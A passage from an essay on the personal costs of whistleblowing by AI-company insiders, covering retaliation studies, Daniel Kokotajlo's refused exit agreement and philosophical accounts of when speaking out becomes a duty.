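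An insider can use a payslip and a share statement to add up the losses that are certain. The losses that are only possible may be much larger, and estimating them requires evidence about how often they happen to people who speak.

### People who rang a support line

The most quoted figures come from a 1999 study by the sociologist Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe, which covered 394 whistleblowers and 218 "silent observers". In an interview, *Whistleblowing is bound to increase* (Joshi, 2005), Rothschild explained how they found their subjects. In the early 1990s the American magazine Parade ran a short article on whistleblowers, with a toll-free number for a support service in Maryland. Nearly 1,000 people called, and the man who ran the service gave Rothschild their phone numbers, which became the basis of the sample.

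Of the whistleblowers who had reported only inside their organisation, 69 percent lost their jobs, counting forced resignations and retirements, compared with 84 percent of those who had gone outside it. Of all the whistleblowers, 84 percent said they had suffered severe depression or anxiety, 69 percent a decline in physical health, 66 percent a severe financial decline and 53 percent harm to family relations.

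About two-thirds also said that employers in their field had blacklisted them, according to Bouville, who cites the 1999 study. Tech Worker Handbook's *Job and Financial Security* puts blacklisting at 64 percent and job loss at 69 percent, citing a law journal article. The figures are so similar that they probably come from the same data, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

These are rates among people who sought help, and people who have not been harmed rarely call a support line. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer badly for it. If 100 of those 200 call the line, along with 16 of the other 800, a researcher who interviews all 116 callers will find that 86 percent suffered badly, although the rate among all 1,000 employees is 20 percent.

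Some writers define whistleblowing in a way that creates the same bias. Bouville quotes C. Fred Alford, who holds that retaliation defines a whistleblower, and that without it the person "is just a responsible employee". By that definition every whistleblower suffers retaliation, so the rate of retaliation is no help to someone still deciding whether to speak.

### Surveys of whole workforces

Researchers can avoid this problem by surveying everyone in a workplace, including people for whom reporting went smoothly. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) presents a survey of 7,663 public servants at 118 agencies. Among those who had reported wrongdoing of public interest, 22 percent said that managers or co-workers had treated them badly as a result. The rest said that they were treated well or no differently. Eighteen percent of these whistleblowers reported bad treatment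 by managers and 9 percent by co-workers, with some reporting both.

A survey of current staff has the opposite fault, because it misses anyone the employer has driven out. Brown estimates that even a very pessimistic allowance for those people would be unlikely to raise the rate above 30 percent. To exceed 30 percent, more than 11 mistreated whistleblowers would have had to leave for every 100 whistleblowers who stayed.

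Other broad surveys give higher figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association, surveyed more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries for a 2023 report. Jaeger writes that 46 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation. For the United States alone, ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) gives 44 percent, up from 22 percent in 2013. Either employers became much harsher in those years or people became more willing to describe rough treatment as retaliation. The word covers many kinds of treatment, including the poor performance appraisals and closer scrutiny of daily work that people reported in a study of retaliation at a large US military base, according to INFORMS, which published the study.

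None of these surveys measures what happens to insiders who warn the public. In the Australian survey, 97 percent of the whistleblowers had gone first to someone inside their own agency, and fewer than 1 percent ever went to the media. The 22 percent figure therefore mostly reflects what happens to people who report internally. Mistreatment by management was more common when the matter went outside the agency, when the accused outranked the whistleblower and when the wrongdoing seemed more serious. All three apply to a researcher who publicly accuses a chief executive of risking everyone's life. But some people go outside because managers have already mistreated them, which may explain part of the first pattern.

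Whistleblowers can also suffer when nobody retaliates. Brown estimates that about 62 percent of the Australian whistleblowers felt more stress from reporting, and that about 43 percent felt extreme stress. The share who felt extreme stress was roughly twice the share who said that anyone had treated them badly. Both percentages are upper estimates, because they rely partly on a smaller survey of volunteers. One volunteer had reported a fraud that ended in successful prosecutions and suffered no reprisals, but afterwards moved to low-key posts to avoid ever finding another fraud.

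An AI insider who publicly accuses the leadership probably faces a higher risk than the 22 percent rate for ordinary workplace reports, but should not expect an 84 percent chance of losing the job. How much higher the risk is depends on the employer. Even within the Australian survey, the share who complained of bad treatment by management ranged from almost none at some agencies to 46 percent at others.

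### Life after losing the job

Averages across all whistleblowers are little help in judging how bad the worst cases are. For *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell studied only people who were no longer in their old role because they had spoken out. Between 2017 and 2018 they interviewed 58 whistleblowers and surveyed 92, whom they found mainly through advocacy groups and personal contacts. Most came from the United States and Britain, and the survey included more public servants than people from private companies.

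Employers had dismissed 63 percent of those surveyed. People who then spent time out of work were unemployed for three and a half years on average. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, only 29 percent said it had not happened to them. Of the 60 who gave their earnings before and after, 40 were earning less and 11 were earning more.

Expenses rose as income fell. Of the 40 people who estimated their legal fees, 23 had spent more than £10,000, including two who had spent over £1 million. Some also paid to retrain, spending about £16,000 on average. Kenny and colleagues estimate that lost income and new expenses together averaged £216,987 a person. Only 42 percent reported a total above £100,000, so a minority with very large losses pulls that average up.

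Disclosure also took up time that people could have used to find work. About 40 percent had spent more than 1,000 hours learning the law, gathering evidence and looking for journalists, politicians and lawyers who would help. One interviewee called whistleblowing "an unpaid job". Two-thirds of those surveyed said their mental health had got worse, and about as many said their physical health had. Some interviewees had attempted suicide. Families lost income and time together, and one man said his relatives had supported him but "were tired of hearing me". Kenny and colleagues found that meaningful new work eased the harm to health.

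They think their figures may be too low, because people with contacts in advocacy groups probably get more help than others who lose their jobs. That is plausible for whistleblowers who have been forced out, but someone who has not yet spoken might never be forced out. An insider who earns $300,000 a year and has a one-in-five chance of three and a half years without work faces an expected loss of $210,000. The actual loss will be either nothing or more than $1 million, and a person with a mortgage may care far more about the possibility of losing $1 million than about the average.

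### The agreement Daniel Kokotajlo refused

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, with a focus on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause that would have barred him from criticising the company for the rest of his life. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company stock they had already earned as part of their pay.

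Kokotajlo refused. The equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, and news outlets valued the equity at an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million. On those figures, the family would have had between $300,000 and $350,000 left without the equity.

Even then, he was not free to say everything, because the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI still applied after he left. He had in effect risked most of his savings for the right to give his opinion of the company and of the danger, but many facts remained confidential, and revealing them could breach his contract. He did not yet have a particular warning in mind, and wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention".

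Kokotajlo confirmed what he had done on 11 May, in a comment on the forum LessWrong. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Sam Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreement and to release former staff from it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the agreements let OpenAI take equity back. Vox reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

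The promise covered Kokotajlo, so he very probably kept his equity. But AIWI reports no confirmation from him, and in places it still describes the equity as forfeited.

If he did keep it, refusing to sign cost him little money in the end. But in April 2024 he had good reason to expect to lose nearly everything his family owned. Another insider in that position should count the expected loss, because OpenAI reversed its policy only after the press had exposed it and might not back down a second time.

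Counts of retaliation also miss the cost of threats that are never carried out. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, according to one estimate that AIWI cites, and nobody was publicly known to have refused before Kokotajlo. If the memo was accurate, OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing it could still have kept hundreds of people quiet.

### What happened to other AI insiders

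Outcomes varied widely among the six people named in AIWI's 2026 review of 22 cases, which includes Kokotajlo's. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident, and then faced surveillance and sanctions at work. He won both legal cases he brought, but he was still unemployed at the time of the review and his compensation came to only about £10,000. More than half of the people who told Kenny and colleagues about their legal fees had spent more than that. Google executives blocked Timnit Gebru from publishing research on the risks of AI, and she was out of the company soon afterwards. Three of the six later founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and one still worked for the company they had complained about.

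Six people are too few to show how often insiders suffer for speaking up, and they are not a random sample, because the review relies on public sources. Those sources can miss people who suffered no consequences, since their stories are less newsworthy, and people who suffered in private and never told a reporter.

Outsiders know even less about what happened to the insiders in the 16 anonymous cases after they spoke, because they can read the disclosures but can't identify the people who made them. Anonymity reduces the risk of retaliation but doesn't remove it. The review includes a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who could have leaked information to the press.

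Some insiders have spoken under their own names with no known retaliation. In June 2024, after the dispute over the exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that listed human extinction among the dangers. Seven signed by name. Neel Nanda was working at Google DeepMind when he signed, and still leads a research team there. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both formerly of OpenAI, now work for Anthropic. Jacob Hilton runs a research centre, Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, and Carroll Wainwright found another technical job within about two months.

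That is a far better record than the one Kenny and colleagues describe, probably because these researchers had rare skills and other organisations in the field shared their worries. Other insiders may not fare as well. Most of the named signatories had already left the company they were criticising. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Someone who criticises one company can also still look for work at its rivals, but Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders are also much less likely to notice a missed promotion than a dismissal.

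### Savings, visas and shares

The same loss hurts some people more than others. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their wellbeing. On that assumption, losing $2 million would hurt a family in Kokotajlo's position about 18 times as much as it would hurt a senior researcher with $20 million. The calculation leaves out future earnings, which may be a young engineer's most valuable asset. An engineer whom other companies will still hire will rebuild the savings, but one they won't hire will lose more in future earnings than in shares.

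A visa can make dismissal much worse. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. When the job ends, the holder has generally had up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different status or leave the country. A spouse whose status depends on that visa may have to leave too, and children may have to change schools. While a citizen with a year's savings can spend several months looking for work or fighting a dismissal in court, a visa holder may have to leave before a court hears the case, even if the law offers protection.

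Seniority probably protects some insiders from retaliation, but not all. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a study of a US military base, found that men with little power in the organisation were more likely to face retaliation than men with more power. Among women, power made no clear difference, and Marcia Miceli, one of the researchers, commented that even women with significant power were not protected. A senior woman at an AI company may therefore not be protected by her rank.

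Vesting gives people at every level a reason to wait. Suppose an engineer has $1.2 million in unvested shares, and $50,000 worth vests each month. Resigning today would forfeit the full $1.2 million, while resigning in a year would forfeit half that. But companies often grant more shares in the meantime, so the sum at stake may never shrink, and an insider who plans to speak after the next vesting date can keep postponing it for years.

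Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changes these incentives. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges or allows a sale, so they need its goodwill to turn their shares into money. After a listing, they can sell vested shares on the open market once any restrictions have ended. Companies that go public commonly bar staff from selling for up to six months, which here would mean until May 2027. During that time, employees have a financial reason to keep quiet, because a warning could lower the value of shares they can't yet sell. Afterwards, someone who has sold enough to live on can speak with much less fear of losing a salary. Unvested shares would still give employees a financial reason to stay, and they can now look up the market price of those shares every day. An insider who sells shares and then reveals a damaging secret may also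 be accused of insider trading.

### What silence costs

Keeping quiet can also harm the insider, and *C* should be smaller by that amount. In a passage Bouville quotes, Rothschild and Miethe observed that people who do nothing become "potentially culpable" and can make easy scapegoats once the misconduct comes out. This applies mainly to insiders who know a hidden fact. If a company conceals a failed safety test and the system later injures people, investigators will ask who saw the result. They are much less likely to blame an engineer for not repeating a fear that nearly 1,400 colleagues had already expressed in an open letter.

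An insider who expects a catastrophe has their own life at stake, but if a warning has only a one-in-20-million chance of preventing it, they have very little selfish reason to speak and would have to do so mostly for the sake of everyone else.

Regret is harder to measure. In the Australian survey, 81 percent of those who had reported wrongdoing said they were very or extremely likely to do so again, and 90 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to. Among those who had been treated badly, the second figure was 59 percent. So most people did not conclude that speaking had been a mistake, even after bad treatment, although they may have wanted to believe they had chosen well. The figures don't show how many employees who stayed silent wish they had spoken.

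The health figures similarly need a comparison between whistleblowers and people who saw the same things and kept quiet, to show how much of the whistleblowers' distress comes from speaking. A researcher who believes the work may kill everyone, and goes on doing it, may already be anxious and sleeping badly. If the silent group is also in poor health, part of the distress comes from knowing about the danger, and an insider would not escape that part by keeping quiet.

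## Whether speaking is a duty when it costs so much

Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which hundreds of other people may have signed. If everyone had a duty to refuse, all those who signed did wrong. Many people would rather admire Kokotajlo without condemning the others, which treats his refusal as supererogatory (good but not required), and they would probably react the same way to public warnings. Whether they are right depends on where a duty to speak could come from and how much it can demand.

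### A duty to prevent harm

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer imagined passing a pond where a child is drowning. You can save the child, but you will ruin your clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you must. Singer's general principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Applied to an insider whose warning would save 40 lives on average and do others the equivalent of 20 deaths' worth of harm, the argument is:

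1. People ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance.
2. Lowering the chance of a catastrophe counts as preventing something bad, in proportion to the lives it saves on average.
3. The insider would lose a career, which matters less than a net gain of 20 lives.
4. So the insider ought to give the warning.

Someone could accept a duty to rescue the child in the pond and still reject the second premise, because the rescuer will almost certainly save the child, whereas this insider has about a one-in-200-million chance of averting a catastrophe.

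The first premise is also stronger than the pond example can support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that a supporting example would have to involve a sacrifice as large as losing both legs to save the child, and people do not agree that this is required. *Study Guide Peter Singer's Famine Affluence and Morality* sets out a weaker principle, which requires us to help only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. A career or the right to stay in a country is clearly significant, so the weaker principle would not oblige an insider to give up either.

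Some philosophers think that rescue is a special duty, stronger than the general duty to do good. Suppose you are on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives when you pass a child drowning in a pond. If rescue were just one way of doing good, you should leave the child and save the two. Many people think that would be wrong. An employee who is the only one to know that someone falsified a safety test just before a release is much like the passer-by. An employee who shares a general fear with 1,400 colleagues is more like a donor, because many others could give the same warning.

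### How much extra weight to give one's own losses

Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982 that morality should let people give their own interests more weight than an impartial observer would, for example up to ten times the weight of a stranger's. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, notes that these interests cover everything a person naturally cares about, including other people's wellbeing, so an insider could give extra weight to a child's schooling as well as to a salary.

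That weight is *M* in the condition for a duty to speak, *prH* > *F* + *MC*. The table continues the earlier example, with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, harm to others equivalent to 20 deaths, and a cost to the insider equivalent to half a death.

| *M* | Lives the warning must save on average before speaking is a duty | Fraction of the danger it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (roughly Singer's stronger principle) | More than 20.5 | 1 in 19.5 million |
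| 10 (Scheffler's illustration) | More than 25 | 1 in 16 million |
| 100 | More than 70 | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 1,000 | More than 520 | 1 in 770,000 |

A warning that removes a ten-millionth of the danger saves 40 lives on average, so the insider must give it if *M* is below 40. Speaking is a duty at Scheffler's figure of ten but optional at the earlier weight of 100. Raising *M* from 1 to 10 raises the threshold only slightly, because harm to other people makes up most of it. If the warning harmed nobody else, the same change would raise the threshold from half a life to five lives.

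Some philosophers let the extra weight grow with the size of the loss. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory*, Tim Mulgan does this to avoid an objection he raises to Scheffler, who applies the same multiple to every loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, you might have to accept a headache if others would gain five times as much, but could refuse to lose your legs or your life unless they would gain 20 or 30 times as much. Even a weight of 30 would leave our insider with a duty to speak, since the threshold would be 35 lives. In *Accommodating Options*, Lazar (2019) accepts that people may give their own interests considerable but not infinite priority. A weight of 1,000 would let someone stay alive rather than save 999 strangers. Some people may accept that, but the same weight is much harder to accept for a career.

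Singer's defenders can reply that any extra weight is suspiciously convenient for people with a lot to lose. An engineer with $1 million in shares has an obvious motive to believe in a large *M*. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Shelly Kagan asks why, if losing a career can excuse someone for failing to save lives, it can't also excuse them for taking lives. Scheffler's defenders need a separate duty not to harm people, and must explain why personal loss counts for less against that duty. The answer may determine whether a researcher who trains a dangerous model can use the same excuse as an employee who only knows about it.

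Duties to prevent harm can also recur, since an insider who has warned about one model may have equally good reasons to warn about the next. On one view, people have a stronger permission to refuse the more they have already given up. Someone who lost most of their savings over a first warning could then decline to give a second, while a colleague who had grown rich and never objected to anything would have a weaker excuse for staying silent.

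### Whether others' silence raises the price

Liam Murphy thinks, mainly for reasons of fairness, that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone else were doing their part. Suppose 200 employees share a fear. If they all spoke on the same day, the company could hardly punish them severely, and each might lose the equivalent of a hundredth of a death. An insider who speaks alone loses 50 times as much. On Murphy's view, the insider does not have to bear that extra loss, which arises only because 199 colleagues kept quiet.

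Murphy's principle seems fair to the insider, but it may be too lenient. If you and someone else could save a third person's life by paying $10 each, and the other person refused, the principle would let you refuse to pay the whole $20, although a life is surely worth that much. Similarly, an insider who could stop a dangerous release by sitting through one unpleasant meeting should go, even if a colleague ought to have come too. The principle also doesn't help the only witness to a hidden test failure, who has nobody to share the burden with.

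Besides the size of the burden, it may matter whether a person is taking part in what they object to. The philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. George is urged to take a job developing them because it will otherwise go to a more eager chemist, who would develop them faster. If only results matter, George should take the job. But he thinks it would be wrong for him to help make the weapons, whatever the other chemist would do. A researcher who leaves an AI company despite expecting a less careful replacement may be thinking the same way.

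### A duty to stop taking part in a wrong

Michael Davis bases the duty to speak on that kind of responsibility. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he argues that the standard theory does not fit real whistleblowers, and he identifies three paradoxes:

- **Burden.** If the duty is like a passer-by's duty to help a stranger, it should require help only when helping is fairly cheap. Whistleblowing is usually very expensive.
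- **Missing harm.** Some whistleblowers were not preventing an injury. When Roger Boisjoly testified about Challenger, the crew were already dead. His testimony helped keep the official record honest, but Davis thinks that calling a false record a "harm" makes the word mean little more than "moral wrong".
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm that they report. If preventing it is what justifies them, few of them seem justified.

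Davis replaces the standard theory with complicity theory. An insider must reveal what they know to the public, or to someone suitable who represents it, if:

1. the information comes from their work for an organisation;
2. they belong to the organisation voluntarily;
3. they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. they believe that their work will contribute to the wrong if they keep quiet, though it may also do so if they speak; and
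5. both beliefs are justified and true.

This removes the paradoxes because the insider takes part in the wrong rather than merely learning of it. A getaway driver's need for income does not justify continuing to help bank robbers. The wrong does not have to injure anyone, and an insider who tries to end their part in it has a reason to speak even if the company continues the wrongdoing. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, argues that civil servants who know of government wrongdoing have a similar duty based on complicity.

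Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, replies that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory or misreadings of famous cases. At least one of them looks avoidable, because a reasonable prospect of success can justify a whistleblower's attempt even if it fails, just as a surgeon can be right to operate on a patient who then dies. The burden paradox is also much weaker if a large enough harm can justify a large sacrifice, as it can in the formula with *M*.

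Kline's main criticism is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, despite the damage they may do to a company's reputation, jobs and share price. People surely care more about learning of dangers than about whether employees avoid complicity. Davis could answer that he was explaining when an insider has a duty to speak, and that the public may have its own reasons for protecting people who fulfil it.

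Minnesota State's *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook on professional ethics, argues that professionals who are complicit in a wrong must object internally and, if that fails, tell the public. This theory is harder to apply to a witness who took no part in the wrong. Ronald Haeberle was an army photographer at My Lai in March 1968, when American soldiers killed more than 500 Vietnamese civilians. He kept his photographs private until November 1969. The textbook says his disclosure went beyond his duty, because he was not a professional with a special duty to the public. That seems wrong to me, because he had powerful evidence, he reportedly had reason to think that atrocities were continuing, and earlier publication might have saved lives. Preventing harm is a much better explanation of his duty to speak than complicity is, and an insider can have either reason to speak without the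 other.

### Whether taking the risk is already wrong

Coxon meets the first two of Davis's conditions, since he worked voluntarily on pretraining and drew on what he learned there. He also believed the companies were "gambling with our lives". But is the gamble wrong even if no catastrophe follows? If not, nobody could know whether complicity theory required a warning until it was too late to give one.

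Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, but there is a 1 percent chance that everyone in the car will die. You would refuse. Now suppose the driver jumps without asking and lands safely. Most passengers would still think that he had wronged them. Häggström's case against the AI companies amounts to this:

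1. The companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. They have not shown that the risk is small enough to accept.
3. The public has not agreed to take it.
4. Exposing people to such a risk without their agreement or good evidence of safety is wrong.
5. So the companies are acting wrongly now, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

Häggström compares AI development with the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report dated 1946 still described further work on the question as "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so nobody could criticise the decision to go ahead if only results mattered. But the decision may still have been wrong if people must have good enough evidence before they risk everyone's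 life.

An obvious objection is that all innovation, like driving to work, imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. Häggström accepts that a risk can be too small to matter, and suggests that even crossing a street has some minute chance of eventually leading to global catastrophe. He also rejects a simple requirement of individual consent, because it would let one person stop any large project, though without a veto some people would face risks they had refused. Instead, he asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

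That answers the objection about vetoes but leaves open how much risk is too much. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2 percent. Häggström thinks the present risk is in double digits and far too high, but he is much less certain that a one-in-a-million risk would be too high. Such a risk would still mean 8,000 expected deaths, but he is unwilling to call it forbidden based on that calculation alone. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

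The taxi comparison also understates what AI might offer. Saving five minutes is a trivial benefit, while faster medical research could save many lives. A seriously ill person may reasonably accept a larger risk than a healthy one, but that does not entitle them to accept it for everyone else, so the lack of a public decision matters even if some people would vote to go ahead.

Anthropic's staff could give a different defence. If a drunk driver will seize the wheel and try the jump at high speed unless the sober driver goes first, the sober driver may be reducing the passengers' risk. A company that builds AI to keep ahead of a more reckless rival may be reducing risk in the same way. Häggström replies that the belief that someone else will do it anyway explains the companies' behaviour but does not excuse it. I think it could excuse a company that lowers the total danger, but the company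 would need evidence that its presence does not make everyone race faster. An insider who believes the defence does not meet Davis's third condition, but one who has good reason to think it false, and whose work contributes to the race, may well meet it.

### Speaking as part of the job

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola (2018) argue that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent may be praiseworthy but is not a duty. In their view, it becomes a duty only when it is part of an organisation's ordinary practice of holding its members to account.

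Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, start from the way jobs in an organisation depend on each other. A test engineer can do useful work only if others record the results honestly and take them into account. When someone misuses a position, the organisation stops working as it should, and the other members share responsibility for putting this right. Bocchiola and Ceva describe reporting the misuse as part of an "ethics of office". Suppose an AI company promises to release no model until a safety team has approved it, and a product manager forges the approval. An engineer who notices should report it, much as an accountant should report a forged invoice. In a company that takes accountability seriously, this should require no great sacrifice.

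Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, would keep disclosure as a last resort rather than make it a routine way of holding people to account. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, objects that Ceva and Bocchiola's view assumes that organisations are already transparent and work well. Where organisations fall short of this, Jing writes, individuals have to take up the moral duty again.

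OpenAI's old exit agreements show what the lack of such an organisation can look like. A company that threatens to take people's savings if they criticise it makes honest reporting much harder. That failure removes the safer way to report, but it does not by itself oblige each employee to go public. Any duty to take the riskier route must come from the harm at stake or the employee's part in the wrong. Executives and directors have a clear duty to build a working channel because they have the power to build one.

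Even a very good internal channel might not resolve Coxon's complaint. The forged approval breaks the company's own rules, so the company can correct it by following them. But Coxon objected to what the companies had set out to do, which was to race towards superintelligence. An employee whose job is to help correct departures from the organisation's purpose has no obvious duty of office to oppose that purpose. Someone outside the company has to be able to hold it to account for its purpose, and in September 2026 no US regulator had clear authority to do so.

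### Whether it is simply a choice

Bouville thinks writers on professional ethics use the language of duty to hide their decision to weigh the public's interests against the employer's and leave out the whistleblower, who will suffer the consequences. He challenges anyone who calls whistleblowing mandatory to sell their house and belongings and send the money to starving people. He says this would save more lives than any whistleblower ever has, and hardly anyone does it. So he argues that it is dishonest to tell other people they must give up everything to save lives.

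This is a fair criticism of commentators who have nothing to lose. But a rule isn't false just because most people fail to follow it, and Singer would say that most of us should give far more. Nor does it follow that insiders may keep quiet whenever speaking would bring them some loss, however small. Bouville's test is about people who would lose everything, and some insiders would still be rich after speaking.

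Bouville is also suspicious of people who say "I have a duty to my family" when they mean "I do not want to sacrifice my career". He must sometimes be right, but parents do have duties to their children, and a child who has to leave the country when a visa ends suffers a real loss. Bouville observes that people are readier to use this excuse for themselves than to allow it to others, so an insider who pleads family duty can test the plea by asking whether they would accept it from a colleague with similar savings.

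Bouville also argues that it is inconsistent to call whistleblowing mandatory and whistleblowers heroes, because a hero does more than duty requires. If we define a hero that way, this is correct for one person in one situation. But the same act may be a duty for a senior researcher with $20 million and heroic for a junior colleague who would lose their home. People can also deserve great credit for doing their duty when it is hard, like a lifeguard who swims out through dangerous surf.

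Bouville's remaining argument is about luck. The Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 because its designers had gone beyond what engineers knew would work. Bouville compares them with Columbus, who took what he considers a far more foolhardy risk and became famous for it. Results also affect how people judge whistleblowers, and Bouville concludes that a whistleblower whose warning achieved nothing made the wrong decision, or perhaps a right one that nobody would want to make.

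Judging warnings about AI by their results would condemn almost all of them, including those most worth giving, because even a warning that saves hundreds of lives on average will almost certainly save nobody. Results would also be unusually poor evidence, because no one would be left to praise the warnings if the catastrophe killed everyone, and few people could tell whether they had helped if it never came. It is fairer to judge insiders by what they knew and how carefully they weighed it, though Bouville is right that this may be little comfort to someone who has lost a career.

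### Four people in the same company

Employees of one company can share a fear of catastrophe and still have very different duties.

| Employee | Reason to speak from preventing harm | Reason from complicity | Duty that comes with the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Strong if they have new test results | Depends on whether their work helps an unsafe system to reach release | Report bad results and object to false claims about them |
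| Capabilities researcher | Often modest if the fear is already public | Strong if building the system is wrong | Report dangers and broken rules in their own work |
| Executive | Strong, though changing the plan may do more than a warning | Direct responsibility for the decision | Answer for the risk and protect people who report it |
| Office worker | Usually weak, but strong if they find hidden evidence | Usually slight | Report wrongdoing they come across at work |

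If a company uses a safety researcher's tests to reassure the public about a system the researcher thinks is unsafe, the researcher's work helps the company release it. This is true even though the researcher may seem the least complicit of the four, because their work is meant to reduce the danger. The researcher is also the most likely of the four to know a fact that would change an outsider's mind, which gives them a stronger duty to speak than a colleague who has only a general fear.

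The capabilities researcher makes the system more powerful. Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* discusses a similar case, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm that others then use to do harm. She contributes to the harm but may not be blameworthy, depending largely on what she could have known. Coxon said that he understood the danger, so ignorance would not excuse him as it might excuse her. By resigning he stopped contributing, but he did not undo his earlier contribution if the companies went on using his work.

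An executive who approves a dangerous training run bears primary responsibility for that decision. If stopping the run would make people safer, the executive has a duty to stop it, and telling the public that it may kill everyone does not fulfil that duty. Dario Amodei's 25 percent estimate is useful to the public, but he also has to justify what Anthropic does given that estimate. An ordinary employee who gives the same figure has much less power to act on it.

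The office worker, perhaps a payroll clerk, adds almost nothing to the danger. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people can be to blame for knowingly participating in a collective harm even if their own contribution has no effect. On that view, the clerk could share some of the blame if they know the company is doing wrong and willingly help it to continue. But Santoro insists that there are degrees of involvement within hierarchies, so a clerk does not share an executive's responsibility merely because both know about the danger. If the clerk found proof of a hidden safety failure, however, they would be in much the same position as Haeberle with his photographs, and could have a strong duty to reveal it despite having done nothing to cause it.

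### What cost can excuse

An insider's permission to stay silent does not include permission to deceive people. Silence usually leaves the public no worse informed, whereas a false assurance may lead them to accept a danger they would otherwise resist. Philosophers disagree about whether personal cost can ever justify breaking a duty not to lie or harm. Some think it can, just as it can justify failing to help, but that the cost must be greater. Others think cost is irrelevant, at least when the lie or harm is serious. On either view, the threat of losing a job gives an engineer a much weaker excuse for signing a false safety report than for not calling a newspaper.

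The duty not to mislead also covers statements that are literally true. Coxon complains, for example, that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. An executive can keep some opinions private, but one who thinks there is a real chance of extinction should not answer a direct question about it with words chosen to suggest otherwise. Declining to comment is evasive, but it does not give listeners a false belief about the danger.

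Raising a concern internally is a greater burden than avoiding lies, and can lead to retaliation, but it is usually a much smaller burden than making a public accusation. Suppose the harm to the insider is equivalent to a hundredth of a death and nobody else is harmed. With *M* at 10 and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, raising the concern is a duty if it would remove more than one part in 4 billion of the danger. An insider who has noticed something that managers may have missed can easily believe that a report would do that much. If the managers already know and have made up their minds, repeating the concern every week may achieve nothing, and one clear objection may be enough.

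Silence inside a company can also mislead. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that people sometimes owe it to one another to speak, and that failing to do so can make them complicit, as when someone knows that a colleague is sexually harassing students and does not report it. Similarly, if a manager asks a safety team whether anyone objects to a release and a researcher with serious doubts says nothing, the others will reasonably take the silence for agreement.

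Personal losses can override the duty to go public more easily than an insider's other duties, because going public tends to bring the largest losses and one more voice often does the least good. An insider who depends on a visa and has only a widely shared fear to report may stay silent without doing wrong. The same insider would have a weaker excuse if they alone could expose a falsified test, and might have none if they had helped to falsify it.

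The excuse can also be temporary. An Anthropic engineer who cannot afford to lose their salary in December 2026 may, by the following summer, be able to live on money from selling shares. If the cost was the only reason silence was permissible, and the warning would still do as much good, the engineer will then have a duty to speak.

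## How a mistaken or badly timed warning does harm

The examples so far have assumed that the harm a warning does to other people, *F*, is equivalent to 20 deaths. That figure was invented, and a real warning could do much less harm or much more. An insider can cause harm by being wrong about the danger, but also by revealing a damaging detail or speaking at a bad time when the danger is real.

### Dangerous details

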